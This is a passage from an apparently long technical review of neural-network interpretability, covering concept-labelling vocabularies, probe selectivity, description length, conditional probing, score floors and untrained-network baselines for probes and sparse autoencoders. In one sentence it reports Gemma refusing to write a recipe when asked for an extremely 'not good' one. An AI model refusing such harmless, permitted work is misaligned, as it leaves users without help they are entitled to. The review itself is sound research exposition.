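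Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the output units of an image classifier, where the right name is known because each unit stands for one class. They measured how close each label was in meaning to the true name, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.42 with the concepts in Broden, 0.47 with a list of 10,000 words, and 0.53 with 20,000 words. When they used the true class names as the list, the average rose to 0.97, and 95% of the units got exactly the right name. The network, the images and the matching procedure were the same each time, so the errors came almost entirely from the list.

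This is good evidence for longer lists. They are also easy to extend, because the user can add a concept by typing a word into a text file. CLIP-Dissect was also faster, labelling five layers of a network in four minutes, while Network Dissection took over four hours. Even when the image collection contained no dogs, CLIP-Dissect named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units.

La Rosa and Gilpin's method also lets users name any concept, using a model that can outline objects from a written description. On the bird network, with a concept list adapted to birds, participants rated the relevance of its labels at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 1.5 for the labels based on ADE20K.

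Even a long list can produce a related but wrong label. CLIP-Dissect labelled one early-layer unit "zebra" when it probably detected stripes, and another "underwater" when it probably detected blue. Adding words will not fix such errors, because the list of the 20,000 most common words must already include "blue". The method averages a unit's activity over the whole image and ignores where the activity occurs, which makes it hard to distinguish an object from its colour or texture.

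The method also always returns its best match. It labeled one unit "music", though human annotators could find no clear concept for that unit. With 20,000 candidate words, one will fit almost any pattern fairly well by chance. Oikarinen and Weng suggest discarding labels below a minimum similarity, and on that basis they estimate that 20–30% of units have no simple description.

Human ratings are a weak check on these labels. Online raters gave CLIP-Dissect's labels an average of 3.57 out of 5, but they gave randomly chosen words an average of 2.61.

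Oikarinen and Weng warn that their CLIP-based method may fail in specialised fields such as astronomy, where CLIP has too little knowledge. *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate such descriptions, points out that CLIP is hard to interpret, so a researcher who uses it to explain a network has to trust a second network that nobody has explained.

A model can also generate descriptions without a list. MILAN, a system trained on human descriptions of units, does this, but it scored only 0.28 in Oikarinen and Weng's test, and its descriptions were often too general. Alternatively, a language model could propose candidates suited to the task, such as bird markings for a bird classifier. This should help with concepts researchers overlooked, but not with concepts that have no name, since the proposals still come from human language.

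Open vocabularies are an improvement for everyday objects and scenes, and there is little reason to keep using Broden's list where CLIP works well. When the right concept is missing, an open vocabulary substitutes a label that is closer to it. This may also make the error harder to notice, because people are less likely to question a nearly right label than "pool table" on a bird detector.

### New words for machine concepts

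Even the best label a language offers can mislead. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that a network's "sentiment" quite matches the human concept, and they worry that familiar words encourage confirmation bias because researchers like to find human concepts in networks.

One remedy is to teach the model a new word. The researcher adds one token to a language model's vocabulary and uses it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". She supplies pairs of responses, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training changes only the list of numbers that represents the new word, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

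In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues tried to capture what Google's Gemma model rates as a good response. They had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word on the best and worst of them. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was extremely "good" in this sense, but refused to provide a recipe when asked for one that was extremely "not good". Most people would put a bad recipe at that end of the scale, so Gemma's concept seems to differ from ours. The effect on Gemma's scores was modest, though, with "good" responses averaging 3.8 out of 5 and "not good" ones 3.2.

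Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the idea more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They trained new words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. They then asked the model what each word meant, and replaced the word with that description in requests to see whether the behaviour was the same. Long descriptions, which a second model had condensed from the answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap. The first synonym the model offered closed only 25%.

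That difference is a problem for methods that give each unit a one-word label. Some of the synonyms were also strange, such as "lack", which Gemma suggested for a word that meant "in a single sentence". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its responses fell from 43 sentences to 16. The same request cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. A person who saw the label "lack" would be unlikely to guess that it meant brevity.

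Other synonyms may reflect the training procedure more than the concept. Each new word started from the numbers for an existing word, and the word for answers that often use "like" started from "single". The model gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" as its synonyms, probably because it was describing that starting point. None of them closed more than 5% of the gap.

Nearly all the concepts in these experiments were human ones that the researchers had chosen in advance. The main exception was a word for responses to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer, a property with an exact definition but no ordinary name. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time when asked with the new word, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead of the word. So a model can learn a word for something people have no word for. But the researchers already knew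 what this word should mean. In the harder case, where nobody has identified the concept, they would first have to find the examples.

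## How much of a probe's score comes from the probe and the input

A researcher can test for the right concept and still misread her probe's score. The probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from the network. The concept may also be so easy to detect in the input that almost any classifier would do well. In either case, a high score is weak evidence about what the network itself has computed.

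### Probes that memorise

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They used part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word in a sentence as a singular noun, an adverb or one of 43 other types. The activations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model that represents each word as a list of numbers, which depends on the rest of the sentence.

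The *control task* assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which was the same for every occurrence of the word. If "dog" was assigned the adverb tag, it was labelled an adverb throughout the data. ELMo cannot have learned these tags. A probe can predict them in new sentences only if it recognises the word from the activations and has memorised that word's tag.

Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are some of their results on ELMo's first layer:

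| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. It has over a million weights, against about 46,000 in the linear probe, so it can memorise far more. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real task is therefore poor evidence that ELMo stores anything about parts of speech in a nonlinear form. A probe with 10 hidden units does almost as well on the real task, which suggests that the large probe's other 990 units were mostly useful for memorising. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not help and left the large probe's selectivity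 at 4.1.

On the harder task of finding which word each word in a sentence grammatically depends on, the large nonlinear probe scored slightly higher with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%).

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). The probe may score higher on the first layer simply because words are easier to identify there, and a word's identity is usually enough to predict its tag. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

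Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its answers, but not that it did so on the real task. Control tasks also need something that recurs in the data. If the researcher with the film reviews gave every review its own random label, any probe would score 50% on new reviews, so she would learn nothing. She could instead give all reviews of the same film the same random label.

### Counting the effort

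To use selectivity, a researcher has to try several sizes of probe and pick one by hand. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure that takes the probe's effort into account. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations *x* but only Alice has the labels *y*, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives each label a probability *p*, she needs

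−Σ log₂ *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

bits. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and a label with a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits.

But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message must let him reconstruct it. In the *variational code*, Alice sends the probe's weights, and weights that need little precision take few bits. In the *online code*, she first sends a small block of labels without using a probe. She and Bob each train the same probe on this block, and she uses it to compress the next one. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process for each new block. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount at each step.

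Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and the first 100 take one bit each to send. For one concept, the probe has learned enough by then to send the other 900 at 0.2 bits each, for a total of 280 bits. For another, the next 400 labels take 0.9 bits each and only the last 500 take 0.2, for a total of 560. The two probes end up equally good, but the second concept took twice as many bits because its probe needed more examples to find the pattern.

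ELMo first gives each word a vector that does not depend on context. A nonlinear probe on these vectors scored 93.7% on the real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode the random tags better. Description length, measured with the variational code, was 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. At the first layer that uses context, the figures were 85 and 470. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on the context-free vectors. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The ranking of ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy also changed with the random numbers used to start training, but their ranking by description length did not.

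Description length is the better measure for a researcher who wants to compare layers or concepts without tuning a probe for each. The two codes remain standard, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes both when explaining its own probes. But she still has to choose a kind of probe, and a short code doesn't show that the network made the concept easy to predict, because the code will also be short if the input already has a simple relation to the concept.

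### The information is already in the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make a more basic objection. They treat probing as an attempt to measure *mutual information*,

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*),

where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about a concept *T*, in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations *R*. By the *data-processing inequality*, processing a signal never adds information to it, so the activations cannot hold more information about the concept than the sentence *S* they come from: *I*(*T*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*).

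Pimentel and colleagues argue that the activations of BERT, a language model from Google, contain exactly as much information about grammar as the text does. They assume that no two sentences produce the same activations, so each sentence could in principle be recovered from its activations, and no information is lost. This assumption ignores the limited precision of numbers in a computer, but it is otherwise mild.

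So if the text reveals a concept, we know before training a probe that the network's activations as a whole contain information about it. This applies to sentiment, sarcasm and concepts nobody has thought to list. A researcher who keeps making her probe more powerful should expect to detect almost any concept that a reader could find in the text, which confirms only that the text reveals the concept.

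Pimentel and colleagues argue that a researcher should always use the most accurate probe she can train, because it gives the closest estimate of the information in the representation. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table of words and tags, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. On their view, memorising is not a fault in a probe, because memory is a large part of knowing a language.

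Pimentel and colleagues compared probes on BERT with probes on fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The fastText probe reduced it to 0.39 bits and the BERT probe to 0.23. BERT left less uncertainty than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, it left 0.36 bits and fastText left 0.23. The paper's theorem implies that a perfect probe could not do worse with BERT, because anyone who can identify the word from BERT's activations can look up its fastText vector. Real probes have limited data and cannot extract all the information in the activations. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and conclude that research should turn to "ease of extraction", which they leave to others to define.

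*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) takes up this idea by measuring *usable information*, which depends on what the reader can do. The paper gives the example of an encrypted document, which holds the same mutual information about its topic as the plain version but is useless to a reader without the key. To measure usable information, the researcher chooses a family of probes, such as all linear ones, and measures how much the best probe in the family reduces uncertainty about the concept. Processing can increase usable information, as decryption does.

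A probe can show that a network represents a concept in a form that this kind of probe can use. The kind of probe and the amount of training data are therefore part of the finding. "A linear probe trained on 8,000 reviews can predict sentiment from this layer" is a discovery about the layer, while "this layer contains information about sentiment" is nearly uninformative. Testing a specific hypothesis is also a better reason to use linear probes than the fear of memorising. If a researcher suspects that the network represents a concept as a direction, a linear probe tests that hypothesis, and a more powerful probe does not.

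### What a layer adds to the words

The concept may have been just as easy to read from the input. Researchers often check this by training a second probe on a simple baseline, such as vectors for single words, and subtracting its score. Hewitt and colleagues show that subtraction can understate what the network adds. Suppose the word alone determines the part of speech in 90 of 100 cases, and a layer keeps only the information needed for the other ten. A probe on the words scores 90%, and a probe on the layer might score 30%. Subtraction gives the layer −60 points, even though it contains exactly the information that the words lack.

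In *conditional probing*, the second probe receives the baseline *B* and the activations *R* together. The layer's contribution is

score(*B* and *R*) − score(*B* alone).

In the example, the probe that uses both the words and the layer scores 100%, so the layer gets credit for ten points. The layer isn't penalized for having discarded information that the words already supply.

Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo, using linear probes. The first layer added 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech to the context-free vectors when measured by subtraction, and the second added 0.16. The figures were 0.22 and 0.20 with conditional probing, so about half of the gap between the layers had arisen because the second layer retains less information about the word's identity. Subtraction also suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers of RoBERTa,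 a successor to BERT, but conditional probing showed that mainly the information available from the word itself fades. Conditional probing did not change the results for sentiment or for names of people and places.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain over a baseline is still hard to interpret without knowing how large it could have been. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes placing every probe score between two reference points. The single-author preprint appeared in October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

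For numerical concepts, Garg uses *R*², the share of the variation that a predictor explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a predictor that always guesses the average. The *floor* is the best *R*² that anyone could reach from a restricted set of simple inputs, which the researcher declares in advance. The *ceiling* is the best *R*² that anyone could reach from the whole input. The difference between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that the probe recovers is

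*U* = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends on how much a gene's activity varies from cell to cell. The floor was the score from sequencing depth alone, which is how thoroughly the laboratory read each cell. In one dataset the probe scored 0.81, the floor was 0.60 and the ceiling 0.97, so the probe recovered 0.21/0.37, or 57% of the headroom. In another it scored only 0.57, but the floor was 0.13 and the ceiling again 0.97, so it recovered 52%. As a share of the headroom, the model's contribution was therefore similar in both datasets, despite the very different raw scores.

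The floor and ceiling also help explain why a score changes. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies correctly, a network has to infer how much the true effect varies between them. On a new kind of data with noisier studies, the probe's score for the combined weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the noisier data contained less information, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling on the original data and 82% on the new data, so the lower score doesn't show that the network's representation broke down. Conditional probing alone would have been misleading, because the gain over the baseline roughly halved.

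### Published probes compared with the text

Garg then computed floors for four well-known studies of language models. For text, the floor came from classifiers and regressions that used only runs of two to four characters from the input and, in some cases, single words and pairs of words. Garg trained them on the same examples as the published probes but gave them no access to the language model.

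In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark reported that linear probes could predict the coordinates of places from the activations their names produced in Llama-2, a language model from Meta. They reported the same for dates. The table gives the published scores for the models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

| Target | Floor | Probe scores | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88, 0.91 | 70%, 77% |
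| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80, 0.86 | 63%, 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22, 0.36 | −17%, 4% |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79, 0.83 | 46%, 58% |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56, 0.75 | 21%, 54% |

Spelling accounts for a surprising amount of the score, since some names include another place, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and others look regional. Even so, the probes recover 63–77% of the headroom for places in the world and the US, so the claim that Llama-2 represents geography still holds at this scale. For New York, the larger model's score is within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the smaller model's is below it. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether the probes are using a map of the city or just the borough names and numbers in the text. Gurnee and Tegmark similarly found that probes did only slightly better than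 chance on boroughs left out of training.

The second study, by Marks and Tegmark in 2023, reported that models represent the truth of a statement as a direction. The floor was near chance for most of its sets of statements, but it was 0.97–0.99 for statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, so a high score on those sets alone shows very little. However, probes trained on the number statements also reached an accuracy of 0.97 on statements about Spanish translations, where the floor was 0.49. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations reached 0.96 and 0.99 on negated translations, where the floor was 0.50. Wording learned from one subject doesn't help with another, so these transfers are the best evidence in the re-analysis that a probe has found something beyond the text.

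Some transfers failed. When the training data contained only "larger than" statements, the 13-billion-parameter model's probe correctly classified just 7% of "smaller than" statements, and the 70-billion-parameter model's probe about 55%. The smaller model's probe had probably learned something like "the larger number comes first", which holds for true "larger than" statements but for false "smaller than" ones. Both successful transfers used training sets that included opposites. A researcher who wants a probe for truth should therefore choose training examples in which obvious cues sometimes accompany true statements and sometimes false ones.

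Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama-2 chatbot. Probes applied after a prompt that asks the model about the user had accuracies of 0.94–0.98. The floor was 0.92–0.98, and all of the probes' accuracies were within the floor's confidence interval. A second set of probes, which they used to steer the model, scored below the floor.

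Much of this comes from the data. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the attribute was meant to be visible in the text. The floor fell to 0.76–0.90 when classifiers trained on conversations by GPT-3.5 were tested on conversations by Llama-2, so they had partly learned GPT-3.5's writing style. Garg says the accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the chatbot represents its users. In the fourth study, on Othello-GPT, a summary of the moves can match some of the early probes.

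### Limits of the floor

The exact percentages for these published probes deserve little weight. Garg set their ceilings to 1 because he could not estimate them: predicting a city's position from its name takes knowledge that the training examples don't supply. This can only lower a positive share. If the true ceiling for places worldwide were 0.95, the 70-billion-parameter model would have recovered 88% of the headroom rather than 77%. The floors may be too low, which would inflate the share, since a better reader of the same text might score higher. A floor of 0.75 would reduce the share from 77% to 64%.

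The formula also becomes unstable when there is little headroom. For the user attributes, the shares range from −117% to 27%, although no probe scored more than four points from its floor. Garg compares the raw scores in such cases, which seems right.

Character fragments contain nearly all the information in a name, so the argument from the data-processing inequality also applies to the floor. The floor is low only because its classifiers were trained on few examples and have no other information about the world. The gap between the floor and the probe's score includes both facts the model memorised in training and anything it computes from the input, and the score does not separate the two.

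The choice of simple inputs matters too. Garg recommends declaring them before looking at the probe's score and, where there is no obvious choice, reporting several floors with progressively richer inputs. For the researcher with the film reviews, word counts from each review would be a good start. If a classifier using only these counts scored 88%, her probe's 95% would recover 7 of the 12 remaining points. For the horse probes, a suitable floor would come from photographs with the horse removed, but a researcher would only think of this if she already suspected that the probes were using the background.

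## Untrained networks as a baseline

Even an untrained network can make a concept easier to predict than it is from the input alone, because its layers combine information from different words and spread it over thousands of activations. A floor computed from the input can therefore be too low. To measure this effect, a researcher can repeat her analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, called the *untrained baseline*. If her sentiment probe scores 95% on the trained model and 94% on the random copy, the 95% is hardly evidence that the model learned about sentiment.

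Adebayo and colleagues made this kind of test well known in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones and compared the maps of important pixels before and after. With some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, the maps hardly changed when the upper layers were randomized. These maps looked convincing because they traced edges in the image, but they revealed little about what the classifier had learned.

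### Why random networks score well

Suppose a layer multiplies its input *x* by a random matrix *W* with at least as many rows as columns. If a linear probe with weights *w* can predict a concept from *x*, there is almost certainly a vector *u* for which *W*ᵀ*u* = *w*. Then

*u · Wx* = *w · x*,

so a probe with weights *u* makes the same predictions from the layer's output. The random weights scramble the input, and training the probe unscrambles it.

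Most layers also apply a nonlinear function, which can make a concept easier to decode than in the input. For example, a linear probe cannot detect a concept that is present when exactly one of two binary inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1. But if a layer also computes *c* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, then *a* + *b* − 2*c* is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. A random layer is unlikely to contain exactly this unit, but some weighted sum of thousands of random nonlinear units will often detect the concept too.

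Thomas Cover described this effect in 1965, and *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) used it to test how much sentence encoders gain from training. A sentence encoder combines the vectors of a sentence's words into one vector. Wieting and Kiela passed pretrained word vectors through three kinds of random encoder and trained only a linear classifier on the result. Over ten tasks, the best random encoder was on average 1.7 points behind InferSent, an encoder trained on a large labelled dataset. It was 0.4 points ahead of SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. On film reviews, accuracy was 78.1% with the random encoder, 79.7% with InferSent and 79.4% with SkipThought.

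The comparison is a little unfair to SkipThought, which used older word vectors. The random encoders also relied heavily on trained word vectors, and Wieting and Kiela conclude that most of the power of such systems comes from those vectors.

The size of the representation also affects accuracy. On a task of sorting questions by type, combining 300-dimensional word vectors directly gave 81.5% accuracy. Using a random matrix to expand each vector to 4,096 dimensions before combining them raised this to 88.8%. A fair baseline therefore needs as many dimensions as the trained network.

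### Word identity

An untrained network gives a word the same random starting vector every time it appears, so a probe can memorise the word's usual tag, much as probes memorised random tags in Hewitt and Liang's control task.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, showed how accurate this can make a probe. They trained a nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units on LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time, to predict parts of speech and *supertags*, 1,327 finer labels that describe a word's role in the structure of its sentence. The table compares the probe's accuracy on the first layer of an untrained network with its accuracy on the first layer of their language model trained on the most text, for different shares of the labelled data. It also gives the accuracy of assigning each word its most frequent tag.

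| Task | Labels used | Most frequent tag | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

With all the labels, the untrained network is only 3 points behind on parts of speech. With 1% of them, it is 20 points behind and does worse than the most-frequent-tag rule. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising combinations of neighbouring words along with their tags, which takes many examples. To check, they trained probes to name the words near a given position. Probes on the untrained networks did better at this than probes on any trained network. Probes on the trained networks did better at grammar despite having less information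 about which words were present, so they cannot have relied only on memorised words.

The amount of labelled data can change which network scores higher. Zhang and Bowman trained one network on a million sentences to predict the sentences before and after each one. With all the labels, it scored 90.8% on parts of speech, below the untrained network's 93.7%. With 1% of the labels, it scored 77.5%, above the untrained network's 74.5%. A researcher who used only the full dataset might have concluded that this training taught the network nothing about grammar. Researchers should therefore compare the two networks at several amounts of data, or use Voita and Titov's description length, which penalizes a network whose probe needs more labels.

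Differences between layers also need to be checked against untrained networks. Earlier work had found that the first layer of translation models was better than the second for predicting parts of speech. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in untrained networks, so the architecture alone can produce it, and it may not reflect how the models organise what they learn.

Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, ran the control on a much wider range of grammar, with 247 tasks in 42 languages. A typical task is to predict the tense of "read" in "I read your letter yesterday". They tested two models trained on about a hundred languages each, multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, with these average accuracies:

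| | Multilingual BERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| Random layers, trained word vectors | 73.5 | 74.7 |
| Everything random | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Always guessing the commonest answer | 41.0 | 41.0 |

The trained version of multilingual BERT beats guessing by 49 points, and the fully random version beats it by 26. Comparing the trained model only with guessing would therefore overstate how much of its score came from learning. The gap between the trained and random versions is still far larger than in Zhang and Bowman's full-data results, perhaps partly because each of these probes had only 2,000 training examples.

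Acs and colleagues also hid nearby words or shuffled the sentence. This changed the random models' accuracy by less than one point, so their probes relied almost entirely on the identity of the target word. The researchers warn that a random model can mislead as a control because it works by a different mechanism from the trained model, and they decided not to use random models as baselines.

Their warning is sound, but it seems a better reason to interpret the baseline carefully than to drop it. For these tasks, the baseline measures roughly how much a probe can achieve by recognising words. A probe on multilingual BERT's trained word vectors alone is a stronger measure of this. It scored about 80%, more than a probe on the version with random layers above those vectors. Compared with the word vectors, the trained layers add about 10 points rather than 17.

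### Units in an untrained image network

Network Dissection would find active regions for every unit even in an untrained network, because it always uses the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. If these regions fell at random, few units would get a label. The regions would cover about 0.5% of any concept's area, so their intersection over union with the concept could not exceed about 0.005, an eighth of the cutoff for a label.

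A filter with random weights still responds more strongly to some colours and patterns than to others, so the regions where it activates may well overlap with a colour or texture label more than chance would predict. Randomly placed regions are therefore too weak a baseline for network dissection, and Bau and colleagues included an AlexNet with random weights among the networks they compared. Their rotation experiment could show that individual units match concepts better than random combinations of units do, but not that training made the concepts available.

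### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Unsupervised discovery has no correct labels to score the results against, so researchers often use automated labelling. A language model describes each latent of a sparse autoencoder from the inputs that activate it most, and researchers then measure how well the description predicts when the latent is active. A high score suggests that the latent stands for something people can understand. Many also take it as evidence that the autoencoder has found a concept the network learned.

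Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this second step in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions of each. The first version had the weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was randomised in a similar way but kept the trained word vectors. As a control, they fed noise into the trained model, giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation.

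For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model, described 100 randomly chosen latents. It then received texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether those tokens activated the latent. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and randomised versions, while the noise control stayed near chance. The trained and randomised scores were further apart on the smallest model. The autoencoders also reconstructed activations with broadly similar accuracy for trained and randomised models.

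The similarity persisted when Heap and colleagues gave some of the autoencoders ten times as much training data and when they varied the number of latents. They also trained deliberately crude autoencoders on the 1-billion-parameter model, with few latents and only four active at a time. These reconstructed the activations much worse but got about the same labelling scores. The labelling score is therefore a poor guide to both the quality of the autoencoder and whether the network has learned anything.

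Individual latents show how a random model can do so well. In one model with its initial weights, a latent responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, running shoes or equipment for practising medical procedures. In a re-randomised model, a latent responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Such latents are easy to predict because they respond to a single token, but their written descriptions can suggest a more abstract concept. For example, the language model described the "Stark" latent as covering people or entities with authority over something.

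To separate these latents from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If *pₜ* is the share of the activity that falls on token *t*, the *token entropy* is

*H* = −Σ *pₜ* log *pₜ*.

A latent that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has 3 bits.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. High entropy alone is not enough to show that a latent represents an abstract concept, because the noise control had the highest entropy and its latents had no good descriptions. Better evidence is a latent that responds to many different tokens and still has a description that predicts its activity.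 In the largest model, Heap and colleagues found such latents only in the trained version.

It is less clear why random layers leave anything for an autoencoder to find. One explanation is that the structure is already in the input. Suppose a word's vector is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists many possible features, only a few of them active, and the columns of *D* are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The same few features are active and only their directions have changed, so an autoencoder can still look for them. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that random nonlinear layers make their inputs sparser, but they don't settle which effect matters more.

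They tested one family of models, and mostly used one dataset and one model to write the descriptions. Their result undermines the inference that a high average labelling score means an autoencoder has found concepts the network learned. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained networks.

### Where training makes a clear difference

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, using one layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Ordinary probes on the activations averaged 94% accuracy with the trained model and 84% with the untrained one. The tasks included identifying a text's language, its topic, the profession of the person it describes and the sentiment of a product review, so probes can identify concepts like these fairly accurately even when the network is untrained.

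The autoencoders differed more clearly. Probes limited to a few latents did much better with those from the trained model than with those from the untrained model, which were about as useful as individual activations, or worse. Labelling scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. This largely agrees with Heap and colleagues, although Karvonen and colleagues used a different scoring test.

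The untrained model scored better on one of the SAEBench measures, which tests whether switching off the latents for one concept makes the probe for that concept less accurate without harming the other probes. Karvonen and colleagues caution that this result may be misleading, because the measure records changes in accuracy and probes on the untrained model start from a much lower accuracy. The score was designed to compare autoencoders on the same network, so it may be of little use for comparing two networks.

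Labelling scores sometimes separate trained networks from random ones. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a clear difference between the two in one-layer transformers, which fits the wider gap that Heap and colleagues found in their smallest model.

The contrast between trained and untrained networks is sharpest for board games. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on networks that had learned to predict moves in chess and Othello. They looked for latents that reliably indicated a piece on a particular square and used them to reconstruct the whole board. On a scale from 0 to 1, reconstruction scored 0.85 for the trained chess network and 0.01 for a random one. For Othello, the scores were 0.95 and 0.08.

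A move record does not list the pieces on the board, so a network has to follow the game to work out the position. Recognising individual tokens helps very little, and a random network has not learned the rules. In ordinary text, however, a single word is often a good clue to the topic or sentiment. Heap and colleagues suggest a related reason for this difference. Meaningful concepts in language tend to be rare, which suits a sparse autoencoder, but a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare.

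The two kinds of study also measured different things. An automated label can score well if a latent responds to any describable pattern, even a single word. The board-game test requires latents to match properties researchers listed in advance. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the test is therefore sensitive to the researchers' preconceptions.

### Choosing what to randomise

The right randomisation depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to know whether training mattered at all should randomise everything, including the word vectors. The network's initial weights are a natural choice, and the developers of Pythia have published theirs. But training changes the size of the weights, and with it the scale of the activations. Heap and colleagues found that models given new random weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, resembled trained models more than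 models with their initial weights did. Using both as baselines guards against mistaking a difference in scale for a difference in what the network represents.

If the claim is about the layers rather than the vocabulary, the random copy should keep the trained word vectors. It is also useful to probe the word vectors alone, which was the harder baseline to beat for multilingual BERT. The noise control is worth running for any new measure because it shows whether the measure can fail. The comparison should also use several random copies, with the same number of dimensions, kind of probe and labels as the trained network. Zhang and Bowman's two untrained networks differed by only about 0.1 points on parts of speech with all the labels, but researchers running a small study cannot assume such stability.

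A clear gap between the trained and random networks shows that training affected the score, but not that the network learned or uses the concept the probe is named after. A network trained on photographs probably becomes good at recognising fields and fences, so a "horse" probe that relies on the background could easily beat its untrained baseline. A floor is still needed as well, because a probe might beat the random copy by ten points and do no better than a classifier that counts words.

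A small gap in probe accuracy between the trained network and its random copy is also inconclusive. The trained network may represent the concept in a more general form, while the probe on the random copy reaches similar accuracy by memorising words. Testing both probes on words absent from their training data would help to distinguish a general representation from memorisation.

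## Concepts that can be read out but are not used

A probe can beat both the floor and the untrained baseline on a concept that does not affect what the network does. Training rewards correct outputs but seldom penalises carrying extra information, so a layer with spare capacity can pass on facts about the input that no later layer uses.

### Tasks that make a concept useless

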